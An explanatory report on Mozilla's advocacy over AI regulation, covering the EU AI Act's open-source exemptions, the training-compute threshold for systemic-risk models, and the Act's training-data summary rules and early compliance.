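# Mozilla's advocacy on AI policy: the EU AI Act, open-source AI and the US debate on open-weight models

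## Mozilla's policy work and what "open" means for an AI model

Mozilla is a group of non-profit and commercial organisations best known for the Firefox web browser. It began in 1998 inside the browser company Netscape, as a community project to write open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use, change and share. Since about 2019 it has also campaigned on artificial intelligence. It wants governments to impose binding duties on the companies that develop the largest general-purpose AI models, and lighter duties on developers who release their models openly. It also wants developers to remain generally free to publish model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model. Mozilla has argued for these positions mainly in Brussels, over the EU's AI Act, and in Washington, where officials have debated since 2023 how to treat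 models that anyone can download.

### Who speaks for Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation is a charity that campaigns on technology policy and funds fellowships and research. The Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox. The group also includes a venture fund and smaller companies that produce the Thunderbird email program and tools for AI developers. In 2024 Mozilla still described the Corporation to US officials as a wholly owned subsidiary of the Foundation. It has since added a non-profit called Mozilla.org, which it likens to an endowment. Mozilla.org looks after the group's assets and owns a small management company for the executives who coordinate the group.

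Two of those executives, president Mark Surman and chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian, put their names to much of the AI advocacy. Surman ran the Foundation for 15 years. Mozilla's leadership page lists both men in those posts, with Nabiha Syed as executive director of the Foundation and Anthony Enzor-DeMeo as chief executive of the Corporation. Alondra Nelson, a member of the Mozilla.org board, was acting director of the White House science office under President Biden.

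The policy specialists' current roles are harder to confirm. Maximilian Gahntz wrote Mozilla's main posts on the AI Act. His author page on the Mozilla blog, *Maximilian Gahntz*, gives his title as AI Policy Lead at the Foundation, but the page may be out of date. Claire Pershan, who also signed work on the EU, was the Foundation's Brussels-based Advocacy Lead in early 2026, according to FOSDEM's speaker page *Claire Pershan* (2026). Linda Griffin, vice-president for global policy, leads the public policy work, including AI (SXSW London's *Linda Griffin*). CPDP's *Tasos Stampelos* lists Stampelos as head of EU public policy and government relations. Jenn Taylor Hodges signed the US work, but it is unclear whether Hodges is still at Mozilla. The Corporation advertised a US policy post in August 2025 (*US Public Policy & Government Relations Manager*, 2025), and the leadership page lists only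 executives.

The Foundation's capacity shrank partway through the campaign. In its 2024 comments, Mozilla put the Foundation's budget at $30 million a year, all of it for philanthropy, advocacy and programmes on trustworthy AI. Del Valle (2024) reported in *Mozilla is eliminating its advocacy division* that the Foundation laid off 30 percent of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions late that October. Pershan's job title more than a year later shows that the Foundation still did some advocacy, but the Corporation, which has a commercial stake in the outcome, has probably taken on more of the work.

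Lobbying follows different schedules in Brussels and Washington. The European Commission drafts an EU law, and the European Parliament and the Council of member governments each decide on their amendments. The two then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, and both must approve it. A US agency publishes questions or a draft rule and accepts written comments from anyone until a deadline. It must consider the comments before it issues a binding rule, but it doesn't have to follow them.

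In 2024, Mozilla commented on a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, to require developers of advanced models to report their plans to it. Mozilla asked what the rule would require of an American who contributes in their spare time to an open project that later crosses the reporting threshold. Such a person may not know who started the project or where the founder lives, and has no control over what the project does next.

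### The interests behind the advocacy

Mozilla argues about AI much as it has argued about browsers. Firefox runs on Gecko, Mozilla's own engine for turning code into web pages. In *Competition, Innovation, and the Future of the Web* (2026), Mozilla's policy team warned that without Gecko, Apple and Google alone would dominate. Kush Amlani, Mozilla's competition counsel, made a similar argument about AI in a joint project with the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. He said that the same large companies are already powerful in many AI markets, and that regulators who fail to act together risk repeating the mistakes of the last 20 years. Surman told Axios in *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age* (2025) that Mozilla wanted to do for AI what it had done for the web. Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* also cites the US export controls on encryption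 in early browsers, which Mozilla considers counterproductive, as a warning against limits on open AI.

Google, a frequent target of Mozilla's criticism, is also its biggest source of revenue, as Surman acknowledged in RTTNews' *Mozilla aims to bring openness and user control to the AI era*. Google pays for its place as a search engine in Firefox. In September 2025 the US judge Amit Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for six years but let these payments continue. Federal and state competition authorities have asked an appeals court to overturn that permission, TechCentral.ie reports. To depend less on search, the Corporation plans to diversify over three years, according to heise online's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI*. Google's money seems unlikely to explain Mozilla's position on open models, since Google keeps its strongest models closed.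 The pressure to find other income is more relevant, because Mozilla is looking for that income in AI.

Mozilla does not train its own large language model (Business Chief's *Can Mozilla's New CEO Make Firefox the Most Trusted Browser?*). It builds software around other developers' models, including a free tool for running language models on one's own computer, any-llm for switching between models, and Thunderbolt, an AI client for organisations that want to keep control of their data. Several of these products are more valuable when good models are free to download, and a restriction on publishing weights would reduce the supply of such models. Mozilla therefore has a commercial reason to oppose such a restriction, regardless of how strong its public-interest arguments are.

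Two partnerships in 2026 increased that stake. On September 16 Mozilla announced that users in the US and Canada would be able to choose Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral, in Smart Window, Firefox's AI browsing feature. Smart Window would also open to users in France. Mozilla presented the deal as a way to defend competition by letting an AI company reach users without owning a browser. Mozilla and Mistral were already political allies, and in November 2025 both were among the 44 signatories of a letter asking European lawmakers to put openness at the core of digital strategy, according to MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core* (2025).

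The other partner is Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal. Mila (2026) announced the collaboration in March as Mozilla's first with a major AI research lab. In September the two set out to build a free package of open-source AI software that a hospital or a small manufacturer could run on its own machines. Mozilla put in an initial 5 million Canadian dollars and the computing company Hypertec 1 million, according to BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (2026). The Canadian government supports the project, and its AI minister praised it in Mozilla's announcement as a way to depend less on foreign technology. Mozilla now benefits directly from public backing for open-source AI, which is one of the policies it recommends.

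### The parts of a model

A programmer who has the source code for ordinary software can read how the program works, change it and rebuild it. An AI model has no single equivalent of source code. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) ask whether the equivalent is the training data, because the weights are derived from it, or the weights, because people modify those in practice. They do not settle the question, and instead divide the model into datasets, code and weights, each with its own components.

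The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, published some of these for its January 2025 model R1 and withheld others. The last column of the table follows the survey of leading models in *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026).

| Component | What it is | What access to it allows | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Running the model on one's own machines, adapting it, studying its internals | Public, permissive licence |
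| Inference code | Software that runs the finished model | Building the model into products, running it more cheaply | Public, permissive licence |
| Training code | Software and settings that produced the weights | Retraining on other data, testing how training choices change the result | Private |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Checking for bias, toxic content and unlawful material | Private |
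| Operational records | Logs and performance figures from live use | Following how the model behaves in service | Private |

The licence and the documentation, which is the developer's written account of how it built and tested the model, apply to every row. For example, Meta published the weights of Llama 4, but under a restrictive licence.

R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, whether or not its data and code are public. A company can run it privately and retrain it on its own documents, but nobody outside DeepSeek can search the data it learned from. Investigators who searched one widely used open dataset for training image generators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Nobel and colleagues list that case among the harms of openness because the dataset had spread the material into popular models, but outsiders could find the problem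 because they had the data. Marcus argues more broadly in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people with only the weights can run a model and adjust it after its main training, but can't improve or investigate it nearly as well as people who also have its data and code.

"Open-source AI" is the more demanding term and means AI that anyone may use, study, change and share. People disagree about which components must be public for a model to qualify. In its 2024 comments, Mozilla told US officials that the most widely accepted definition for AI came from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software. Mozilla itself uses the term more loosely. It introduced the Mistral partnership as "a new, open-source AI model alternative" without stating which components Mistral had published. In its report on the Mila partnership, The Logic noted that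 some critics do not accept open weights as truly open source.

Openness also has limits as a way to reduce concentration, the purpose Mozilla most often has in mind for it. Basdevant and colleagues, several of them from Mozilla, concede that adapting a large model to a specialized field can require a substantial investment in processors. Developers who get the weights for free still have to pay for that hardware, so open weights do not necessarily weaken the dominance of the best-funded laboratories.

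The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Researchers often call them foundation models. A provider develops a model and places it on the EU market, while a downstream developer adapts someone else's model or builds it into a product. The Act classifies the most capable models as GPAI models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It also requires GPAI providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content (the training-data summary). In the US, much of the debate over open models concerns marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines.

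### The Columbia Convening and its framework

In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Surman, his then colleague Ayah Bdeir and Camille François of Columbia University drafted an open letter that presented openness as an antidote to AI's dangers. More than 1,800 people signed it, according to *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. The letter did not define "open". In February 2024 Mozilla and the institute brought together more than 40 researchers, company founders and civil society staff to work out a definition at the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. A smaller group drafted a background paper beforehand. Basdevant and colleagues published the proceedings that May, and in 2026 François and colleagues published the framework in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, as *Unpacking Open Source Artificial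 Intelligence*.

The Convening's framework describes openness component by component. The proceedings sort earlier attempts by method. Some researchers had placed models on a gradient, such as Irene Solaiman's six levels, which run from fully closed through access over the internet to downloadable and fully open. Others gave models scores, as in a Stanford index with 100 indicators. The research group EleutherAI criticised that index for encouraging people to treat transparency as a goal in itself rather than a means to things like accountability. The Open Source Initiative wanted a yes-or-no definition. The framework gives no verdict on whether a model is open, so "public weights, private data" can be a complete answer.

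They also hold that safety is a property of the whole system. A chatbot is a model plus an interface, filters on what goes in and out, and logs of its use, and the company that deploys it can add protections that the bare model lacks. A model alone, they argue, lacks the context to tell use from misuse. This is a good reason to look beyond the weights, and the approach works well for a business that wants a safe chatbot. But it doesn't make releasing the weights harmless, because someone who downloads them to do harm builds the system and can leave the filters out. Nobel and colleagues, who don't oppose openness, stress that once weights have spread, the developer can't recall them, patch every copy or enforce safeguards on other people's machines.

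Surman, a co-author, emphasises in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that the framework deliberately prescribes no single correct level of openness. Developers and regulators are meant to use a shared vocabulary to weigh the trade-offs case by case. The framework does leave that choice to them, but the group behind it was not neutral. Surman describes his co-authors as allies, and they included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the Convening. The 2024 proceedings open by declaring that openness "must continue to be defended as a global priority". This does not make the framework less useful for describing what developers publish, but it does make it weaker evidence that open release is safe, which the group did not set out to test.

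Legislators who give open models lighter duties have to decide which models count as open, and the AI Act sets its own test. Nobel and colleagues consider the Act's idea of openness too simple. They make a similar complaint about the 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency. That report dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights. They worry that officials who see only "open" and "closed" models will find it easier to contemplate an outright ban than a rule about one component.

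## The EU AI Act: general-purpose models and the open-source exemptions, 2022 to 2026

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. A system for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and had to meet requirements on data, documentation, testing and human oversight, while a spam filter had to meet almost none. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer had no duties under the draft. The duties fell on whoever adapted the model to a high-risk use, or fine-tuned it by training it further on their own data.

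Mozilla's brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* (November 2022), which lists Gahntz and Pershan as contacts, argued that the Commission's rule would burden small businesses and relieve some of the world's biggest companies of responsibility for technology they had built. Mozilla expected much the same from the Council's October 2022 draft, which covered the original developers but let them avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions. Mozilla also opposed putting every duty on the original developer, who can't test a model properly without knowing how customers will use it.

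### Company A and company B

Mozilla wanted to assign each duty to whoever was best placed to meet it, and gave a hypothetical example. Company A asks job applicants for writing samples and wants AI to summarise them. It pays company B for online access to a language model, without receiving the model itself, and fine-tunes the model on samples and summaries from earlier applicants.

Neither company can comply alone. Company A has to document the training data and the model's design, but it can't see the data B used for the original training, and B may treat that data and the design as trade secrets. Company B doesn't know how A will use the summaries, so it can't test their accuracy for that purpose or plan suitable human oversight. It also can't see the data A used for fine-tuning. Under Mozilla's proposal, B would meet every requirement it could, undergo a conformity assessment (the check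 that a high-risk system meets the law before it goes on the market) and give A the information needed for the rest. Company A would test the tool in realistic conditions and make sure people oversaw it throughout recruitment.

Mozilla proposed to exclude models released openly, and not as a commercial service, from its scheme if downstream developers received the information they needed to comply. Anyone who adapted such a model for a high-risk use would become the provider, as in the Commission's draft. The Council's draft and an opinion from the Parliament's legal affairs committee would both have given volunteers who published a model all of a provider's duties, and Mozilla feared that volunteers would stop publishing.

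A company that downloads an open model instead of paying for a closed one therefore carries all the duties itself, which is the outcome Mozilla criticised for closed models. Mozilla answered that much of the necessary information would be public. That is true if the training data is public too, but a company using an open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1, whose training data is private, would know no more about the data than a closed model's customers do. On a strict reading of Mozilla's condition, a developer who published only the weights would not have qualified for the exclusion.

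The final Act, in force since August 2024, divides the duties between A and B but requires less of B than Mozilla wanted. As the provider of a GPAI model, B must document the model for regulators and give companies like A the information they need to build on it. If the recruitment tool is high-risk, A must meet the requirements for high-risk systems and take the tool through a conformity assessment, which B doesn't need for its model.

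### The fight over the 2023 drafts

In 2023 the Parliament added specific duties for foundation models to its version of the Act. That version exempted open-source AI components in general, but not foundation models. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complained in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* that the draft was "one size fits all", treating a powerful new model the same as a small improvement to an existing one, and a commercial launch the same as researchers sharing their work. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might regulate open projects as if they were commercial products.

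GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and three other organisations detailed their objections to the Parliament's proposals in a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The Parliament wanted developers to run a quality management system, which presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law, and to involve independent experts, which could mean paying outside auditors. Developers would also have to log the resources used in training, although only the owner of the computers can measure these accurately. They would have to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had operated for nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity. These objections are persuasive because they identify specific duties that a volunteer project could not perform.

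The coalition accepted that all foundation models on the market, including open ones, should meet baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. It wanted to reserve heavier duties for models in commercial use or above some threshold. Stability AI wanted the main duties to apply only to models deployed, or intended for deployment, in systems of concern such as high-risk ones. The final Act adopted a threshold, but it exempts most open models from a documentation duty that the coalition was willing to accept.

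### What the Act exempts

The Act treats AI systems and the models inside them separately. Article 2(12) exempts systems under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots and generated content, among other things. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) points out that the remaining systems pose minimal or no risk and have no duties anyway. The law firm Orrick calls the exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). Article 25(4) gives a little more relief by exempting developers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose AI models, from supplying written documentation when someone builds their work into a high-risk system.

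The exemptions for GPAI models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), matter more. The table shows which duties they remove.

| Duty | Closed model below systemic risk | Open model below systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Give documentation to downstream developers | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
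| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

In July 2025 the Commission explained how it interprets these provisions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It kept the copyright and training-data duties for open models because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how they complied with copyright law.

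### Mozilla's requests and the final text

Mozilla made its main requests on open source in the summer of 2023, as the Parliament and the Council prepared to negotiate the final text. Mozilla's *Openness and AI* asked for duties proportionate to what open projects can manage, and for clear rules on licences, components and commercial activity. Gahntz repeated the call for proportionate duties in an August letter to the Parliament's negotiators, *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023). A footnote explained that Mozilla had small, community-run projects in mind and was not seeking an exemption for its own commercial activities.

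Gahntz also asked the negotiators not to let developers escape their duties with a boilerplate disclaimer against high-risk use. The Act's GPAI duties have no such exception. But under the European Commission's rules, if a developer clearly excludes any distribution or use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market can become the model's provider and take on those duties instead.

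Mozilla wanted the exemptions to require licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out limits on how people may use the software. It argued that if legislators also wished to favour more restrictive licences, they should do so openly and leave the definition alone. The Act does not refer to the Initiative's definition, but it similarly requires that anyone be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users. The guidelines' one departure from Mozilla's request is that a licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. That is a reasonable concession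 to safety, but it leaves developers unsure which restrictions will be accepted.

Mozilla also asked the legislators to specify the minimum set of components that a developer must release, and mentioned weights and training data as candidates. The minimum set in the Act consists of the model's weights and other parameters, information about its architecture, and information about its use, which according to the guidelines includes the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers can keep training data and training code private.

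Third, Mozilla requested clear criteria, including revenue, for deciding when an open project becomes commercial. It asked, for instance, whether a developer with a day job becomes a commercial actor by accepting some money to maintain an open component. It pointed to the debate over the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, where it thought the answer was probably a revenue threshold of 10 to 20 million or more, with room for exceptions.

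The Act contains no such threshold. Its duties apply only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid for or free, and it does not cover models built solely for scientific research. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide that Hugging Face wrote with Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, still called the exact limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question". It refers readers to the EU's general guidance on product law, which does not normally treat occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities as commercial. Mozilla's part-time maintainer would probably have no duties under the Act, but that depends on the individual case.

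A model that does fall under the Act loses the open-source exemptions if its developer monetises it. According to the European Commission, a developer monetises a model by charging for commercial use, by making users buy support, by offering it only on a site that charges or shows advertisements, or by collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless security strictly requires that data. Developers may offer optional paid support and premium versions as long as the model itself stays free, and transactions between microenterprises are also allowed. Uploading a model to a public repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

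### The compute threshold

An open model loses all these exemptions once it counts as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute. For the usual design of language model, a standard estimate of that compute is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

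Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, and an error of that size would not move either model across the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters.

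The larger example matches the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of eight models above the threshold in August 2024, according to estimates cited in Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*. Osborne reports, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, that there were 25 by February 2025. A fixed threshold covers more models as developers spend more on training, so a growing share of the best open models will probably lose the exemptions unless the Commission raises the threshold. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does pose such a risk.

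In his 2023 letter, Gahntz had criticised the Parliament for defining foundation models by the breadth of their training data alone, and pointed out that parameters and compute matter too. The threshold accounts for both, since compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data.

The developer of a model above the threshold must test it, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. For an open model, most of the benefit of these duties has to come before release, because protecting the weights from theft achieves little once they are public, and the Commission's power to order a model off the market doesn't extend to copies that people have downloaded.

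The threshold affects downstream developers much less. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. Training on Company A's writing samples would use far less. Even a company that exceeds that limit only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

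### Openness as a way around the law

Critics object that exempting open models encourages large companies to call their models open to avoid regulation. In *Open source and AI*, the French firm inno3 argues that the Act's "minimalist" definition allows this practice, known as open-washing, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor the practical ability to reproduce the model. It cites Meta's Llama as a supposedly open model with a restrictive licence.

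Mozilla had raised the same danger in 2023, arguing that companies can use shifting meanings of "open" to reduce oversight and that openness can become "little more than a facade". It pointed out that well-resourced companies such as Meta and Stability AI had developed some of the most widely used open models, in some cases deliberately for commercial use. It proposed the strict licence test, the minimum set of components and a case-by-case assessment so that a company could not escape liability simply by labelling a model open source.

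The example that inno3 gives fails the licence test. Hugging Face and its partners list Llama 3-8B, a small model far below the compute threshold, among those that get no exemption because of their licence. The objection about training data is stronger. A large company can publish the weights of a mid-sized model under a permissive licence, keep the data private, sell optional services around the model, and still qualify. It then doesn't have to give regulators technical documentation, and has to give downstream developers only the information that the exemption requires it to publish. In 2022 Mozilla would have exempted an open model only if its users received everything they needed to comply with the Act. The final exemption is looser and does not distinguish between Meta and the volunteer projects that Mozilla wanted to protect.

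Still, the company avoids only some paperwork and having to appoint an EU representative. It must follow copyright law and publish the training-data summary, and the exemptions don't cover its most powerful models. The Act therefore gives large companies a modest advantage for releasing weights. The greater burden falls on businesses like company A that have to document a model whose developer doesn't have to tell them much about it.

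### From exemptions to public money

The GPAI duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mozilla published the guide with Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation in the first days of the new regime. Its interactive flowchart helps developers work out whether they are providers, which duties apply to them and whether they qualify for an exemption. Mozilla welcomed the rules in *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* as something it had long advocated, because they stop large laboratories from passing all their responsibilities down to smaller developers.

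Mozilla then asked for direct public support. On November 13, 2025, it headed the signatories of an open letter to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025). The signatories wanted governments to stop favouring proprietary products in public tenders and to create dedicated funding for open-source AI, including through a new EU Sovereign Tech Fund. They also asked for reserved capacity on publicly funded computers, easier access to non-sensitive public data, and help for public bodies and companies in using open-source technology.

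Such support could help with the cost of hardware, which the exemptions don't reduce. It would also bring business to several signatories. Mistral, Red Hat and Nextcloud sell products or services based on open technology, and Mozilla has its own AI products to promote. Groups that are not likely suppliers, such as AlgorithmWatch and Wikimedia Europe, also signed.

Six days later the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a set of amendments to simplify the Act. The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *AI OMNIBUS*, 2026), and the amendments took effect on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into other products. They also add bans, including one on apps that create fake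 nude images of people, and give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, a larger enforcement role (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the changes).

None of these main changes concerns the open-source exemptions, but the delay affects the division of duties that Mozilla sought in 2022. Company B already has to document its model, while company A has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements for its recruitment tool. Job applicants will wait longer for protections such as testing and human oversight.

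Mozilla does not appear to have taken a public position on the omnibus. In August 2025, before the proposal, Mozilla noted talk of revising the Act and calls to "stop the clock" on enforcement, but neither supported nor opposed them. It said only that it would keep working to make the Act a success and that good regulation and innovation complement each other. It may have expressed a view since then in a coalition letter or in private. The digital rights network EDRi, by contrast, immediately opposed the Commission's plans in a statement titled *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections*.

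## Training-data transparency and liability for harm, 2023 to 2026

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data. Developers had been disclosing less and less about their data. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not of GPT-4's, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). Mozilla partnered with Open Future, a European think tank on digital openness, to try to make the required summaries useful.

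The Act left the contents of the training-data summary to a template that the EU's AI Office would write. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests" exercise their rights under EU law while taking account of trade secrets, and should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". Mozilla and the Commission later disagreed, in effect, about how much detail those phrases allow.

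### The blueprint and the template

The Parliament added the transparency duty because of copyright holders. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out, and a novelist who has opted out can't check whether a developer complied without knowing where its data came from. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) argued in *Sufficiently detailed* that many other people also have a legitimate interest in this information. Individuals have a right to see, correct and delete their personal data. Researchers need to trace a model's faults to its data, and companies need to know which biases to test for. The brief also covers consumers, children, and smaller developers looking for data to license.

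Warso and colleagues accepted that some information deserves protection but rejected trade secrets as "a blanket justification" for withholding information. They pointed out that secrecy can harm competition, for example by helping large companies obtain preferential deals with publishers. After a workshop with experts, the same three published a revised list of fields in September 2024, *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*. The Commission issued the official version, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, in July 2025.

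| Subject | Blueprint | Official template |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | Number of works and tokens, number of datasets, gigabytes | One of three ranges for each type of content; for text, under 1 billion, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion tokens |
| Datasets | Every dataset, with its share of the total | Names of public datasets that exceed 3 percent of the public data of their type; a general description of the others |
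| Scraped websites | Weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains for each type of content | Top 10 percent of domains by amount of content; for small firms, the top 5 percent or 1,000, whichever is lower |
| Licensed data | Source, licence, and whether the deal is exclusive | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Source and licence | Names only if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
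| AI-generated data | Method of generation | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
| Personal data | Legal basis, anonymisation, how long the provider keeps it | No equivalent fields |
| Processing | Filters and their cut-off points, sampling, labelling, recruitment of labellers | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |
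| Diversity | Steps taken, and the proportions of languages, regions and other categories where feasible | Languages, and other characteristics if the information is readily available |

The Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It asked for little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know what they licensed. That reasoning works for copyright, but it doesn't help a small developer who wants to know whether a rival has an exclusive deal with a publisher. The template does go further than the blueprint on AI-generated data. It asks providers to name the models whose output they trained on, which reveals whether they have copied a competitor's abilities through distillation.

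In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso credits the joint work with influencing the template's list of interests, its categories of data sources and its coverage of every training stage. The list of interests does closely match the 2024 brief, although the Commission also drew on more than 430 consultation responses. Warso mainly objects that the AI Office gave up detail under industry pressure, and the rule on scraped websites is the clearest example. The template calls for a list that is "representative" across types of content but doesn't define the term. Suppose a developer scrapes 900 websites for text and 100 for images. Separate lists of the largest 10% of each type would contain 90 text sites and 10 image sites. A single list of the largest 10% overall would also have 100 entries, but all of them could be text sites if the developer chose a measure of size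 that favoured text.

The Commission had a reasonable legal basis for rejecting parts of the blueprint, since most people would consider cut-off points for filters and recruitment criteria for labellers technical details. The size ranges are harder to defend. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard found that xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all reported more than 10 trillion text tokens, as did an open model with only three billion parameters. The questions about sources were more informative. OpenAI, Meta and xAI reported using all six kinds of data Maynard compared, including data from their own users, while the Swiss AI Initiative reported using only public datasets for its open model Apertus.

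### The first summaries

OpenAI gave only a brief description of GPT-5's training data when it released the model in August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, and Google did the same with Gemini 3 that November, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Mozilla.org funded the study.

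To grade these documents, the researchers turned the template into 242 checks. They gave each check 1 point if the information was sufficient, half a point if it was partly sufficient and nothing otherwise, then weighted the points by the check's importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score.

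| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But the researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary. Because Phi-4 came out before August 2025, Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish one.

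The grades show how fully a developer answered more reliably than they show whether it obeyed the law. The researchers counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who volunteered more. They also gave full marks for sections that a developer could truthfully answer with "no", so developers of models with few kinds of data had less to explain and fewer chances to lose points. Bria, for example, reported using only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. Outsiders also cannot check any of the answers against the data itself.

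The three researchers argued in a separate article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded laboratories can too. This is convincing on cost, but it doesn't address the laboratories' concern about confidentiality, since a team that trains only on public datasets has little to keep secret.

### Publication and enforcement

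OpenAI, Google and xAI have all published summaries since. By August 7, 2026, days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 summaries and considered another 20 models overdue (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80 summaries, with 46 models overdue. The overdue models include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its open-weight GPT-OSS, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and a developer may be able to argue that one summary covers several versions of a model.

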